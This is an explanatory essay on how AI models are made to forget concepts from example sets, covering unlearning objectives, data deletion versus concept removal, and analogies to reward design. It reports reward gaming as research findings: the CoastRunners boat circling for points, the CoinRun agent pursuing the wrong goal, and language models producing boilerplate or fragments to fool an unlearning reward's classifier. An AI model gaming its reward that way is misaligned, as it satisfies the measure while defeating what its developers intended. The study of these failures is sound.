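# Specifying a concept to remove from an AI model through examples

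## How a model is made to forget from examples

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses the influence of particular training data, a piece of knowledge, or a way of behaving. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most of the early work served a legal purpose. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", which someone may invoke after a company has trained a model on their data. Researchers have since applied the idea to copyrighted books, artistic styles, toxic language and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) singles out dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications, as a particular obstacle to using unlearning for safety.

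Retraining a large language model from scratch on cleaned data is generally infeasible because of the scale of the data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes this in its review of more than 180 papers. Developers therefore adjust the finished model, and they usually use examples to specify what it should lose. But a finite set of examples fits many concepts, so the model may lose one that nobody meant to remove, much as an agent trained on a flawed reward can learn the wrong goal.

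### From a request to two sets of examples

A developer might want a language model to lose its knowledge of the Challenger disaster, the break-up of an American space shuttle 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986. To turn this request into data, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, used a language model to extract 25 facts about the disaster, checked them, and generated questions about each. A direct question names the shuttle and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff it broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks which shuttle it concerns. Fifteen variants of every question, with the answers, make up the forget set, which is the set of examples that show what the model should lose. The forget set is only a sample of the target concept, which is the knowledge of the disaster itself, however someone asks about it.

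The developer also needs a retain set, examples of what the model should keep. Without one, the easiest way to stop the model from answering questions about the disaster is to stop it from answering any questions. The retain set of Peleg and colleagues starts close to the target, with facts about the shuttle Challenger unrelated to its loss, such as the year of its first flight. It then covers less closely related topics, starting with the shuttle Columbia and continuing to other accidents and space missions. Some retain questions share only their form with the forget set (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres), and some share only a word (the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench). The rest cover general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

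Nobody can write out the full list of things to keep, because it consists of everything else the model knows. Peleg and colleagues conclude that "the retain set thus defines the effective forget set." If no retain example mentions the shuttle's earlier flights, the data don't specify whether the model should forget those flights along with the disaster.

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that arrive with no examples, such as a demand that a model stop reproducing a song. Someone then has to find the relevant text. Lines from *Never Gonna Give You Up* appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review, and in one training corpus the matching passages are spread over at least 147 documents. The text can also be older than the work. About a fifth of The Weeknd's *Red Terror* overlaps with a corpus that predates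 the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Jha and colleagues point out that stopping a model from copying lyrics word for word is also easier to define than removing a concept, because the model is supposed to retain information about the author, the genre and the plot. Qiu and colleagues report that when a request concerns a person, a book or a capability, researchers usually simplify the problem by collecting text related to the target and treating it as the forget set.

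### The objective and the methods that recur

Once the two sets exist, most methods fine-tune the model to minimize a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; S) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, S for the forget set and R for the retain set, and λ sets the weight of retaining relative to forgetting. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) uses this form of the objective. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate weight for each term, which is equivalent up to scale.

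The retain term is usually the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. Singh and colleagues instead penalize any departure from the original model's output distribution, which preserves the model's behavior without teaching it the retain set's answers. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, randomly draws one retain example for each forget example, so that the amount of computation scales with the size of the forget set. A run may therefore use only a small sample of a large retain set.

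The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the answer y to a question x. It minimizes the average of log p(y|x) over the forget set. This average has no lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the updates continue long after the model has stopped producing the answer. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent without a retain term and observed what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Adding a retain loss gives a variant called gradient difference, or GradDiff.

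**Negative preference optimization (NPO)**, from the same paper, puts a floor under the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y|x)}$$

The ratio r is the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability under the original model. For each example, the NPO gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as r falls further. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore have little effect on the updates. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially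 more slowly than gradient ascent.

**Refusal training** uses a cross-entropy loss to train the model to give a fixed reply, such as "I don't know", to every question in the forget set. This addresses a problem with methods that only push the model away from the old answer. Those methods don't specify a replacement, and Singh and colleagues found that the model then tends to emit random tokens.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** acts on a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the forget loss pulls the activations for forget-set text towards a target c·u, where u is a random direction fixed beforehand and c is a scaling constant. The retain loss keeps the activations for retain-set text close to those of the original model. The later layers should then receive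 little usable information about text that resembles the forget set.

These formulas include S and R but not the target concept. The network's behavior on every other input depends on how it generalizes from S and R.

### Data deletion and concept removal

Whether the fine-tuning worked depends on which model it should have produced. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two answers to this question that the literature had conflated.

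Write D for the training data and A for the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. On the first reading, the developer wants the model that would have resulted from training without the listed examples, A(D \ S). This is the retraining reference for data deletion. Training involves randomness, so the comparison is between two distributions over models. One standard definition requires that, for every set E of possible models,

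$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{U} \in E] + \delta$$

and likewise with the two probabilities exchanged, where U is the output of the unlearning procedure. Small values of ε and δ mean that an observer could hardly tell the unlearned model from a retrained one.

On the second reading, the listed examples S represent a larger set, S-full, which contains every training example that expresses the concept or behaviour. The reference for concept removal is A(D \ S-full), a model that never trained on any instance of the concept.

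Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between deleting examples and removing a concept with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three shapes still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because stars were rarer. Under concept removal, the model should fail on all circles and stars, including those outside the forget set.

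The difference becomes extreme when the model never memorized the forget set. Feldman defines memorization as the probability that a model gives an example its assigned label when the example was in its training data, minus that probability when the example was not. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, because no model would give that answer without having trained on it. An ordinary photograph of a cat, correctly labelled, scores close to zero.

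If S contains only examples of the second kind, A(D \ S) is nearly the same as A(D), and the right way to perform data deletion is to leave the model unchanged. Concept removal from the same S would require a large change. For example, dropping a single encyclopedia article on the Challenger disaster from a web-scale corpus would probably change the model very little, because so many other pages cover it.

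The common objective fits neither reading well. Georgiev, Park and colleagues call the mismatch with data deletion "missing targets". The loss on each forgotten example should match that of a model retrained without the forgotten examples, but developers don't know this value. It differs from example to example and may be no higher than before. A model that had never seen a Harry Potter book could still do well on the sentence "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more", which might as easily come from another novel or a legal case. A procedure that raises the loss on every listed passage will raise it too far on passages like this one. For concept removal, a high loss on the listed passages doesn't determine what the model does with passages that are not on the list.

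A further difficulty with concept removal, noted by Triantafillou and colleagues, is that S does not uniquely specify the concept when it is a strict subset of S-full. Every question in the Challenger forget set is about the Challenger disaster, but also about a shuttle accident, American spaceflight, and an event of the 1980s. Each of these descriptions has its own S-full and hence its own reference model, and the forget set is equally compatible with all of them. Data deletion avoids this underdetermination because the list of examples is itself the specification. The two tasks coincide only when the list is complete, apart from a case that Triantafillou and colleagues say will not arise in practice. They leave open how much of S-full a forget set must contain before removal generalizes. Experiments with incomplete forget sets address this question.

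Their definition, which they offer as a sketch, has two limits. It needs a well-defined subset of the data behind the concept, which a general skill such as detecting edges in images may not have. It also assumes that the forget set came from the training data, which is often untrue in work on language models. Peleg and colleagues generated their questions for the purpose, so the model had presumably never trained on those exact items and there would be no literal influence to delete. Their forget set can only indicate which concept to remove.

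### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for data deletion, where there is a precise list of what to delete and the result can be compared with a retrained model. Other kinds of forgetting, they argue, depend on a policy about what the model should and should not do, which involves subjective choices that the training data cannot settle. For example, someone must decide whether a model that must not help with bombs should also lose broadly relevant chemistry, and whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

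They worry that if any failure to answer counts as unlearning, a model that refuses everything does very well, although a model retrained without the data would often still answer from what it learned elsewhere. They also describe a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to remove them. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still keep the general skill it learned from the traces. Data deletion requires removing that skill too, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it.

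The argument for removing a whole concept, and not only the influence of the listed examples, comes from safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) measures hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and describes the aim of removal as "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". The unlearning procedure is not given the test questions. For biosecurity, its forget set is a collection of research papers. Nobody could list every passage from which a model might learn to make a pathogen more transmissible, so a method that removed only the influence of the listed papers would leave most of the hazardous knowledge in the model. The paper acknowledges that unlearning will delete too little or too much if the distribution is misspecified.

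Triantafillou and colleagues agree with the safety researchers that generalization is needed, because no one can list every instance of an unwanted behaviour. They use "unlearning" for concept removal and "untraining" for data deletion. Yoon and colleagues make almost the same distinction but use "unlearning" for data deletion. As a compromise, they would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that each qualifier has its own guarantee and baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues are wary of such labels because it is unclear whether "data unlearning" describes the procedure's input or its outcome.

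Most of this is convention, but the point about subjective choices is substantive. The definition with S-full gives concept removal a retraining reference, so the task has some structure, but somebody still has to decide which documents belong to S-full. Whether a chemistry textbook counts as part of "bomb-making" is the sort of choice Yoon and colleagues mean, and a formal definition only moves that choice to an earlier step.

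### Under-forgetting, over-forgetting and suppression

Removing a concept can fail in two ways. In under-forgetting, the model keeps the concept in cases that the forget set did not include. Peleg and colleagues test for this with indirect questions held out of training, such as "How many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" The question does not contain the name "Challenger", so a model that has learned to refuse when it sees the name may still answer 73. In over-forgetting, the model loses knowledge outside the concept, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep. Both can happen in the same model. If its forgetting is tied to the word "Challenger", it would fail the question about the ocean trench and still answer the one about January 1986.

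Both terms apply only when the goal is to remove a concept. If the goal is data deletion, it does not count as a failure when the model still answers questions about the disaster using what it learned from other documents.

Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, distinguish three conditions that people call forgetting: never having known something (or having lost it so completely that the result is the same), having lost it imperfectly, and knowing it but not acting on it. Suppression is the third condition, in which the knowledge stays in the model but certain inputs no longer bring it out.

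An experiment by Krishnan and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, together with questions about half of the people. Then they applied unlearning with a forget set that contained only questions and answers about some of the others, such as where each person worked. After refusal training, the models' score at completing the biographies of those people never fell below 98 percent. The researchers think the model very likely just memorized "I don't know" as a response to that kind of question, because the phrase had never occurred in the training data.

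Gradient ascent on the same kind of forget set, which contained questions but no biographies, did lower biography completion. The drop was larger for people whose biographies had been rare in training than for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often. The choice of algorithm and the model's training history therefore both affected how far the forgetting spread beyond the form of the examples.

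## The argument from reward design: many concepts fit the same examples

Designers of reinforcement learning systems faced this problem before unlearning developers did. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the designer writes the rule that determines the reward. That rule stands in for what the designer wants, much as a forget set does for the concept to be removed.

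### A boat and a coin

A reward rule is misspecified when it rewards something other than what its designer wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and assumed that the score would reflect that goal, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course, despite repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats.

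A stand-in reward is unhackable if no change of behavior that raises it can lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) shows more generally that when the agent may adopt any policy, including randomized ones, a stand-in that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. The result is less restrictive when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from.

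Even when the reward is right, an agent can learn a wrong goal that matched the right one throughout training. This is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a tall wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as capably as before. "Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the tall wall" had all earned the same reward in training, and the researchers needed further experiments to show that "go right" described the agent's behavior better than "go to the tall wall".

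A raw success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment with the same game, in which an agent with this training still got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent, which shows how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

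### What plays the part of the reward

In unlearning, the forget set, the retain set and the loss together correspond to the reward, and the target concept corresponds to the designer's intention. The listed examples correspond to the training levels, and every other input the model will receive corresponds to the levels with a moved coin.

The boat's counterpart is a model that satisfies the loss in a way the developer didn't want, even on the listed examples. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues got from gradient ascent is an example, since it does make the unwanted answers improbable. The coin's counterpart is a model that treats every listed example as intended but has lost a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies the target concept in the examples but isn't part of it. This would happen if the model's forgetting were tied to the word "Challenger". A better loss may cure the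 gibberish, but it wouldn't show whether the developer meant the word or the event.

CoinRun differs from unlearning in that its reward is correct in every possible level, including levels the agent never played, so the designers could have corrected the agent just by moving the coin during training. A forget set and a retain set cover only the items in them, and somebody has to decide about each new item. This blurs the line between misspecification and misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts a goal as misspecified if it is under-specified and so has several interpretations. By that definition, an incomplete forget set is already misspecified. Someone who regards the concept as the specification, and the list as a training sample from it, would call the same failure misgeneralization. Either way, the problem is that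 the examples fit more than one concept.

### Twenty-seven concepts and three examples

Suppose a developer wants a language model to lose its knowledge of chess. Suppose also that texts differ only in whether they are about chess, whether they are questions or prose, and whether they are in English or French, which gives eight types of text. If a concept can require, forbid or ignore each of the features "about chess", "phrased as a question" and "in English", there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible concepts. The concept "about chess" requires the first feature and ignores the other two.

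The developer fills the forget set with English chess questions and the retain set with French prose about other things. A single English chess question rules out every concept that forbids any of the features, which leaves 8 of the 27. A thousand more English chess questions rule out nothing further. The French prose rules out the concept that ignores all three features and therefore covers every text. Seven candidates remain:

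- about chess
- a question
- in English
- a chess question
- about chess, in English
- a question in English
- a chess question in English

All seven concepts fit every example, however many the developer collects. For each of the other six types of text, some of the concepts cover it and others don't. The removal should include French prose about chess, but only one of the seven concepts covers it. Three of them cover English questions about cooking, which the model should keep.

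Now suppose the developer chooses three items more carefully: an English chess question to forget, a piece of French chess prose to forget, and an English question about cooking to keep. The two items to forget differ in language and phrasing, so the concept can't depend on either language or phrasing. The item to keep rules out a concept that covers everything, which leaves only "about chess".

Adding the French chess prose alone to the original two sets would have reduced the seven candidates to one. Adding only the retained cooking question would have left four: chess, chess questions, chess in English, and chess questions in English. None of these would cause over-forgetting, but the last three would leave some chess knowledge in place. In this small world, at least, varied forget examples guard against under-forgetting, and including nearby retain examples helps guard against over-forgetting.

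All of this assumes there are only 27 concepts. If any set of text types can be a concept, there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts. The three well-chosen items settle three of the eight types and leave 2⁵ = 32 concepts. One of the 32 is "about chess, and also any question in French". Exactly 16 of the 32 cover any given type that the developer didn't list, so the examples give no reason to forget that type or to keep it. To single out one concept, the developer would have to list all eight types.

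### Why the examples need help from a bias

In machine learning, the set of concepts that fit the examples is called the version space. The careless choice of examples left seven concepts in the version space, and the careful choice left either 1 or 32, depending on which concepts were eligible to begin with. Riddle (1999) concludes in a lecture note that a learner with no prior assumptions about the target "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". Candidate elimination, the standard procedure for computing a version space, can generalize only because it assumes that the target is a conjunction, a list of required feature values. That assumption cut 256 concepts to 27. Machine learning researchers call it an inductive bias. Tom Mitchell (1980), quoted by Gordon and desJardins, defined a bias as any ground for preferring one generalization to another, other than consistency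 with the examples.

Once the class of concepts is fixed, it is possible to calculate how many examples a helpful teacher needs. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, look for a sequence of labelled examples that only the target concept fits, so that any learner consistent with the examples must arrive at it. The teaching dimension of a class is the length of the shortest such sequence for whichever concept in the class is hardest to teach:

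$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

𝒯(c) is the set of sequences that single out the concept c. For conjunctions over n features, Goldman and Kearns prove that a concept that depends on r of them needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. "About chess" depends on one feature out of three, so it needs three examples. Their method starts with two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, then creates the negative examples by changing the relevant features of the first one, one at a time. This yields the three items above. Adding irrelevant features doesn't increase the number of examples needed, so three would still single out "about chess" if texts had twenty features. Without the restriction to conjunctions, the teacher would then have to label all 2²⁰ types of text, more than a million.

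Some small classes of concepts are also hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns give the example of a class with one concept that covers everything and, for each item, a concept that covers everything except that item. Teaching the concept that covers everything takes an example of every item, because each example rules out only one of the other concepts. A developer who wants a model to forget all of chess has the same problem if the model might instead forget all of chess except the Sicilian Defence, or all of chess except rook endings.

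A teacher in this theory also knows which features the learner uses. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), shows why that matters. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that people examine before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions for emeralds examined afterwards. Mentioning a date does not make "grue" more contrived than "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that people rely on "green" because they have used it in many earlier predictions, so the preference comes from their history rather than from the emeralds.

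In the chess example, a learner could have a grue-like feature in place of "about chess", one that is true of English texts about chess and of French texts about anything other than chess. This learner would also have 27 concepts, but "about chess" wouldn't be one of them, and none of the 27 would fit the three well-chosen items. A developer doesn't know in advance which features a network's updates will follow. The bias in unlearning comes from the network, its earlier training, the loss and the optimizer, and nobody chose that bias with the target concept in mind.

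### When the ambiguity does no harm

The candidates that still fit the examples matter only if they lead to different results. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for algorithms that infer a reward from data, such as an expert's demonstrations or a person's choices between pairs of behaviors. Several rewards can fit even an infinite amount of such data. If two rewards would make an expert behave identically, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

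Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be the result that someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards. In unlearning, f would give a concept's verdicts on the listed examples and g its verdicts on the inputs that the model meets in use. Suppose that users of the chess model only ever ask questions in English. The seven candidates then amount to two. Four of them remove the answers to chess questions and leave other questions alone, and three remove the answers to all questions. One retained question about cooking eliminates those three, and it no longer matters which of the other four the model has lost.

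This reassurance does not hold when the inputs change. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they studied are sufficient for finding the best policy in the same environment. They also prove that, for a broad class of data sources, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment responds to actions differently. For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and its average reward is 5. The rewards for the two states could be 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, or 1,000 and −990. If the action always leads to the first state in the new environment, its reward there is 10, 0 or 1,000, depending on which pair is correct. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, so it does not apply directly to forget sets. But the chess model is in a similar position when someone asks it for an essay in French.

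### Reading the examples as evidence

One response to an imperfect reward is to treat it as an observation about the true reward, rather than as the definition of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't properly account for lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive through lava.

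They model Alice as someone who probably writes a reward that works well in the environment she has in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here w̃ is the reward Alice wrote, w* is the true reward and M̃ is the training environment. The expectation is the true value of the routes ξ that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃, φ(ξ) lists the features of a route, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Because M̃ contains no lava, rewards that penalize lava explain what Alice wrote just as well as rewards that ignore it. The robot therefore plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and drives around the lava. In simulations with lava on 5 percent of the test map, robots that reasoned this way entered it less often than robots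 that took the reward literally. The advantage shrank when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

A forget set can be read in the same way, by asking how the developer chose the examples. Suppose it holds ten chess questions in English, and the concept "about chess" covers four equally common types of text, including this one. If the developer drew the examples at random from the whole concept, the list is about a million times more likely under the narrow concept "a chess question in English" than under "about chess". Under "about chess", the chance of drawing that type ten times in a row is only 1 in 4¹⁰. If the developer had no other material, the list is equally likely under both concepts. The examples are identical in the two cases, and none of the standard losses contains any information about how the developer collected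 them.

Caution is also harder to define for unlearning than for the robot. A model that forgot everything covered by any of the seven candidates would keep only French prose about things other than chess, while one that forgot only what all seven cover would lose only English chess questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit a similar drawback, since their cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Their method also needs a prior that gives some weight to the true reward or a good approximation of it. They expect the best use of the remaining uncertainty will be to ask the designer more questions. In the chess case, one question could be enough. If the developer says that French chess prose should go too, "about chess" is the only candidate left.

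### Where the analogy breaks down

A reward applies to everything the agent does, so the CoastRunners agent could exploit the lagoon because the score counted there too. A forget loss applies only to a fixed list of texts, and the optimizer doesn't search for new texts that would lower the loss, which leaves less room for such exploits. Any change in how the model handles other texts is a side effect of changing parameters it uses for all texts.

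The retain set has no exact counterpart in a reward. A reward for collecting coins does not list what should stay the same about the agent. Designers can add a penalty for side effects or for departing from an earlier policy, but these penalties discourage change in general, whereas a retain example marks a particular case as outside the concept. In this respect, a developer doing unlearning can specify the target more precisely than a reward designer can.

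Much of the worry about goal misgeneralization concerns agents that use their skills to pursue an unintended goal. The analogy doesn't support that worry in unlearning, because a model that has lost the wrong concept does not pursue a wrong goal as a result. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that goal misgeneralization resembles shortcut learning in classifiers, which is a closer comparison for unlearning. A standard test for shortcut learning is Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background usually indicates the kind of bird.

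Some recent work, however, uses a literal reward. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used reinforcement learning to make language models forget ten famous people, including Serena Williams, Karl Marx and Confucius. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward, and makes the above-average answers more likely. They wanted the model to answer a question about Marx with useful information on the wider topic, without revealing anything specific to Marx.

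They compared four rewards. One gave a point to any answer that contained no term from a list of forbidden terms. Another did the same but paid more if a classifier judged that the answer was not a refusal. A third relied on another language model, which graded answers against a rubric for useful, leak-free discussion of the broader topic. The last paid for refusals, as a contrast. Before the reinforcement learning, the models had some ordinary training on answers of the desired kind. A separate model then judged answers to prompts held out from training. These are the medians over the ten people for a model with 3 billion parameters:

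| Reward | Useful on the broader topic | Leaks facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden terms | 60% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| No forbidden terms, no refusal | 95% | 45% | 32.5% |
| Rubric | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | 6.7% | 0% | 100% |

An answer can fall into more than one column. Under the rubric reward, most answers avoided the person but stayed useful on the broader topic, as the rubric specified. On RWKU, a standard benchmark for forgetting real people, all four rewards lowered the score for remembered facts. The median drop was 0.316 for the forbidden-terms reward and 0.261 for the refusal reward, so the benchmark scores barely reflected how differently the models behaved.

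Some models also exploited the reward, as in the boat example. Without the preliminary training, some models trained with the anti-refusal reward learned to produce boilerplate about AI policy, which the classifier accepted as an answer. Under the refusal reward, some of the largest models wrote terse fragments that the classifier took for refusals.

The reward and the model's starting point can explain these differences, but the examples can't, because the prompts were the same under all four rewards. With the forbidden-terms reward, the smallest model refused or avoided the topic in 98.3 percent of its answers, while the largest did so in 18.3 percent and leaked facts in half. Without the preliminary training, the rubric reward produced learning in only eight runs, none of them with the largest model, because a reward can't reinforce a kind of answer that the model never writes. The study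 used one training run per person and condition, so it can't separate differences between people from chance. It is good evidence that misspecification happens in unlearning, but it has less bearing on underdetermination because the researchers varied the reward and not the choice of examples.

### The case for natural concepts

The chess example gives all 27 concepts equal weight, but a trained language model surely doesn't. Its training data contains a great deal about chess and very little that depends on the category "chess questions in English". If models and people divide the world into similar concepts, a few examples may be enough to indicate the intended one, as they are when one person explains something to another. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has defended a general version of this idea, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many different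 learners arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world is organized that way.

The idea makes the chess problem much smaller. If only single features count as natural, the careless choice of examples leaves three candidates, "about chess", "a question" and "in English". One retained English question about cooking rules out the last two, so the developer needs no French examples. Defenders can add that the CoinRun agent is a poor guide to language models, because it learned from the pixels of one game and had no other source for the idea of a coin.

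Even such agents sometimes needed little correction. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment but varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. Neither result required examples of every case, although the 256-concept version of the chess problem suggests they would be needed.

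Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues are less encouraging. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Color and shape are both natural concepts, so naturalness did not guarantee that the agent would follow the intended one. In a maze where the reward was cheese, they varied its position within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

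Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why a few distinguishing examples may or may not help. Suppose that training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the levels that separate the two goals make up a share of training no larger than ε, then some policy within the margin pursues the wrong goal entirely. With the coin moved in 2 percent of levels, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.02, so the agent will learn to pursue the coin only if training is sensitive to differences that small. In a forget set of 1,000 texts of which five are in French, ignoring the French ones would lower the average score by at most half a percent. The theorem shows only that such a failure is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training against the worst case instead of the average prevents it, provided that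 the designer can produce the levels that separate the goals and reward them correctly. For a forget set, the designer would have to think of including French texts.

The case for natural concepts is strongest for targets with names and fairly clear boundaries, like chess or the Challenger disaster. It is weaker for dual-use knowledge, because the line between virology that helps vaccine developers and virology that helps someone build a weapon reflects a judgment about risk. There is no obvious reason for a model's own categories to follow that line.

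Sharing the concept is not enough either, because the algorithm still has to remove it. In the experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, the refusal-trained models could presumably identify which person each question was about, but they learned only to refuse one type of question.

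## What has been proved about removal from examples

The chess example came from a toy world with three features. Researchers have proved more general limits on removal from examples, though mostly for simple learners such as linear regressions rather than large language models. The proofs are short enough that a reader can see which steps depend on the learner being simple and which would apply to any model.

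### Deleting the same examples from the same model

Plain gradient ascent uses only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) call such methods forget-only. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, they prove that whether a forget-only method can always match the retraining reference for data deletion depends on how the model learned, and that for several standard learners none can.

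A forget-only procedure, which receives only the trained model and the records to delete, cannot always match retraining. Suppose a learner infers the pass mark of an exam as the midpoint between the highest failing score and the lowest passing score. Two classes each have a fail at 40 and a pass at 50, but the other pass is at 52 in the first class and 90 in the second. The learner returns 45 for both. If the student who scored 50 asks for deletion, retraining gives 46 for the first class and 65 for the second. A forget-only procedure receives the number 45 and the record "50, pass" in both cases, so any number it returns will be at least 9.5 marks off for one of the classes.

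Making the procedure random doesn't help. Suppose that, at least 99 percent of the time when there is nothing to delete, the procedure returns a mark within 5 of the one it received. (Without some such requirement, a procedure that always returned the same number would pass the test.) After the deletion, its output has the same distribution for both classes. The ranges 41–51 and 60–70 don't overlap, so for at least one class the output misses its range at least half the time. The same procedure, applied to the retrained model for that class with nothing to delete, misses the range at most 1 percent of the time. In the earlier definition of data deletion, with δ = 0, the factor e^ε must then be at least 50, whereas a good guarantee requires it to be close to 1.

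Radić and colleagues prove this for a family of distance measures called Rényi divergences, indexed by a number α greater than 1. If N datasets give the same model, but deleting the same examples leads to N clearly separate retrained models, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \log N + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}$$

Here u is the probability of missing the right range when there is nothing to delete, which was 1 percent in the exam case. The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of the procedure's output landing in each of N separate regions sum to at most 1. A companion bound, which is stronger when N is small, gives the factor of 50.

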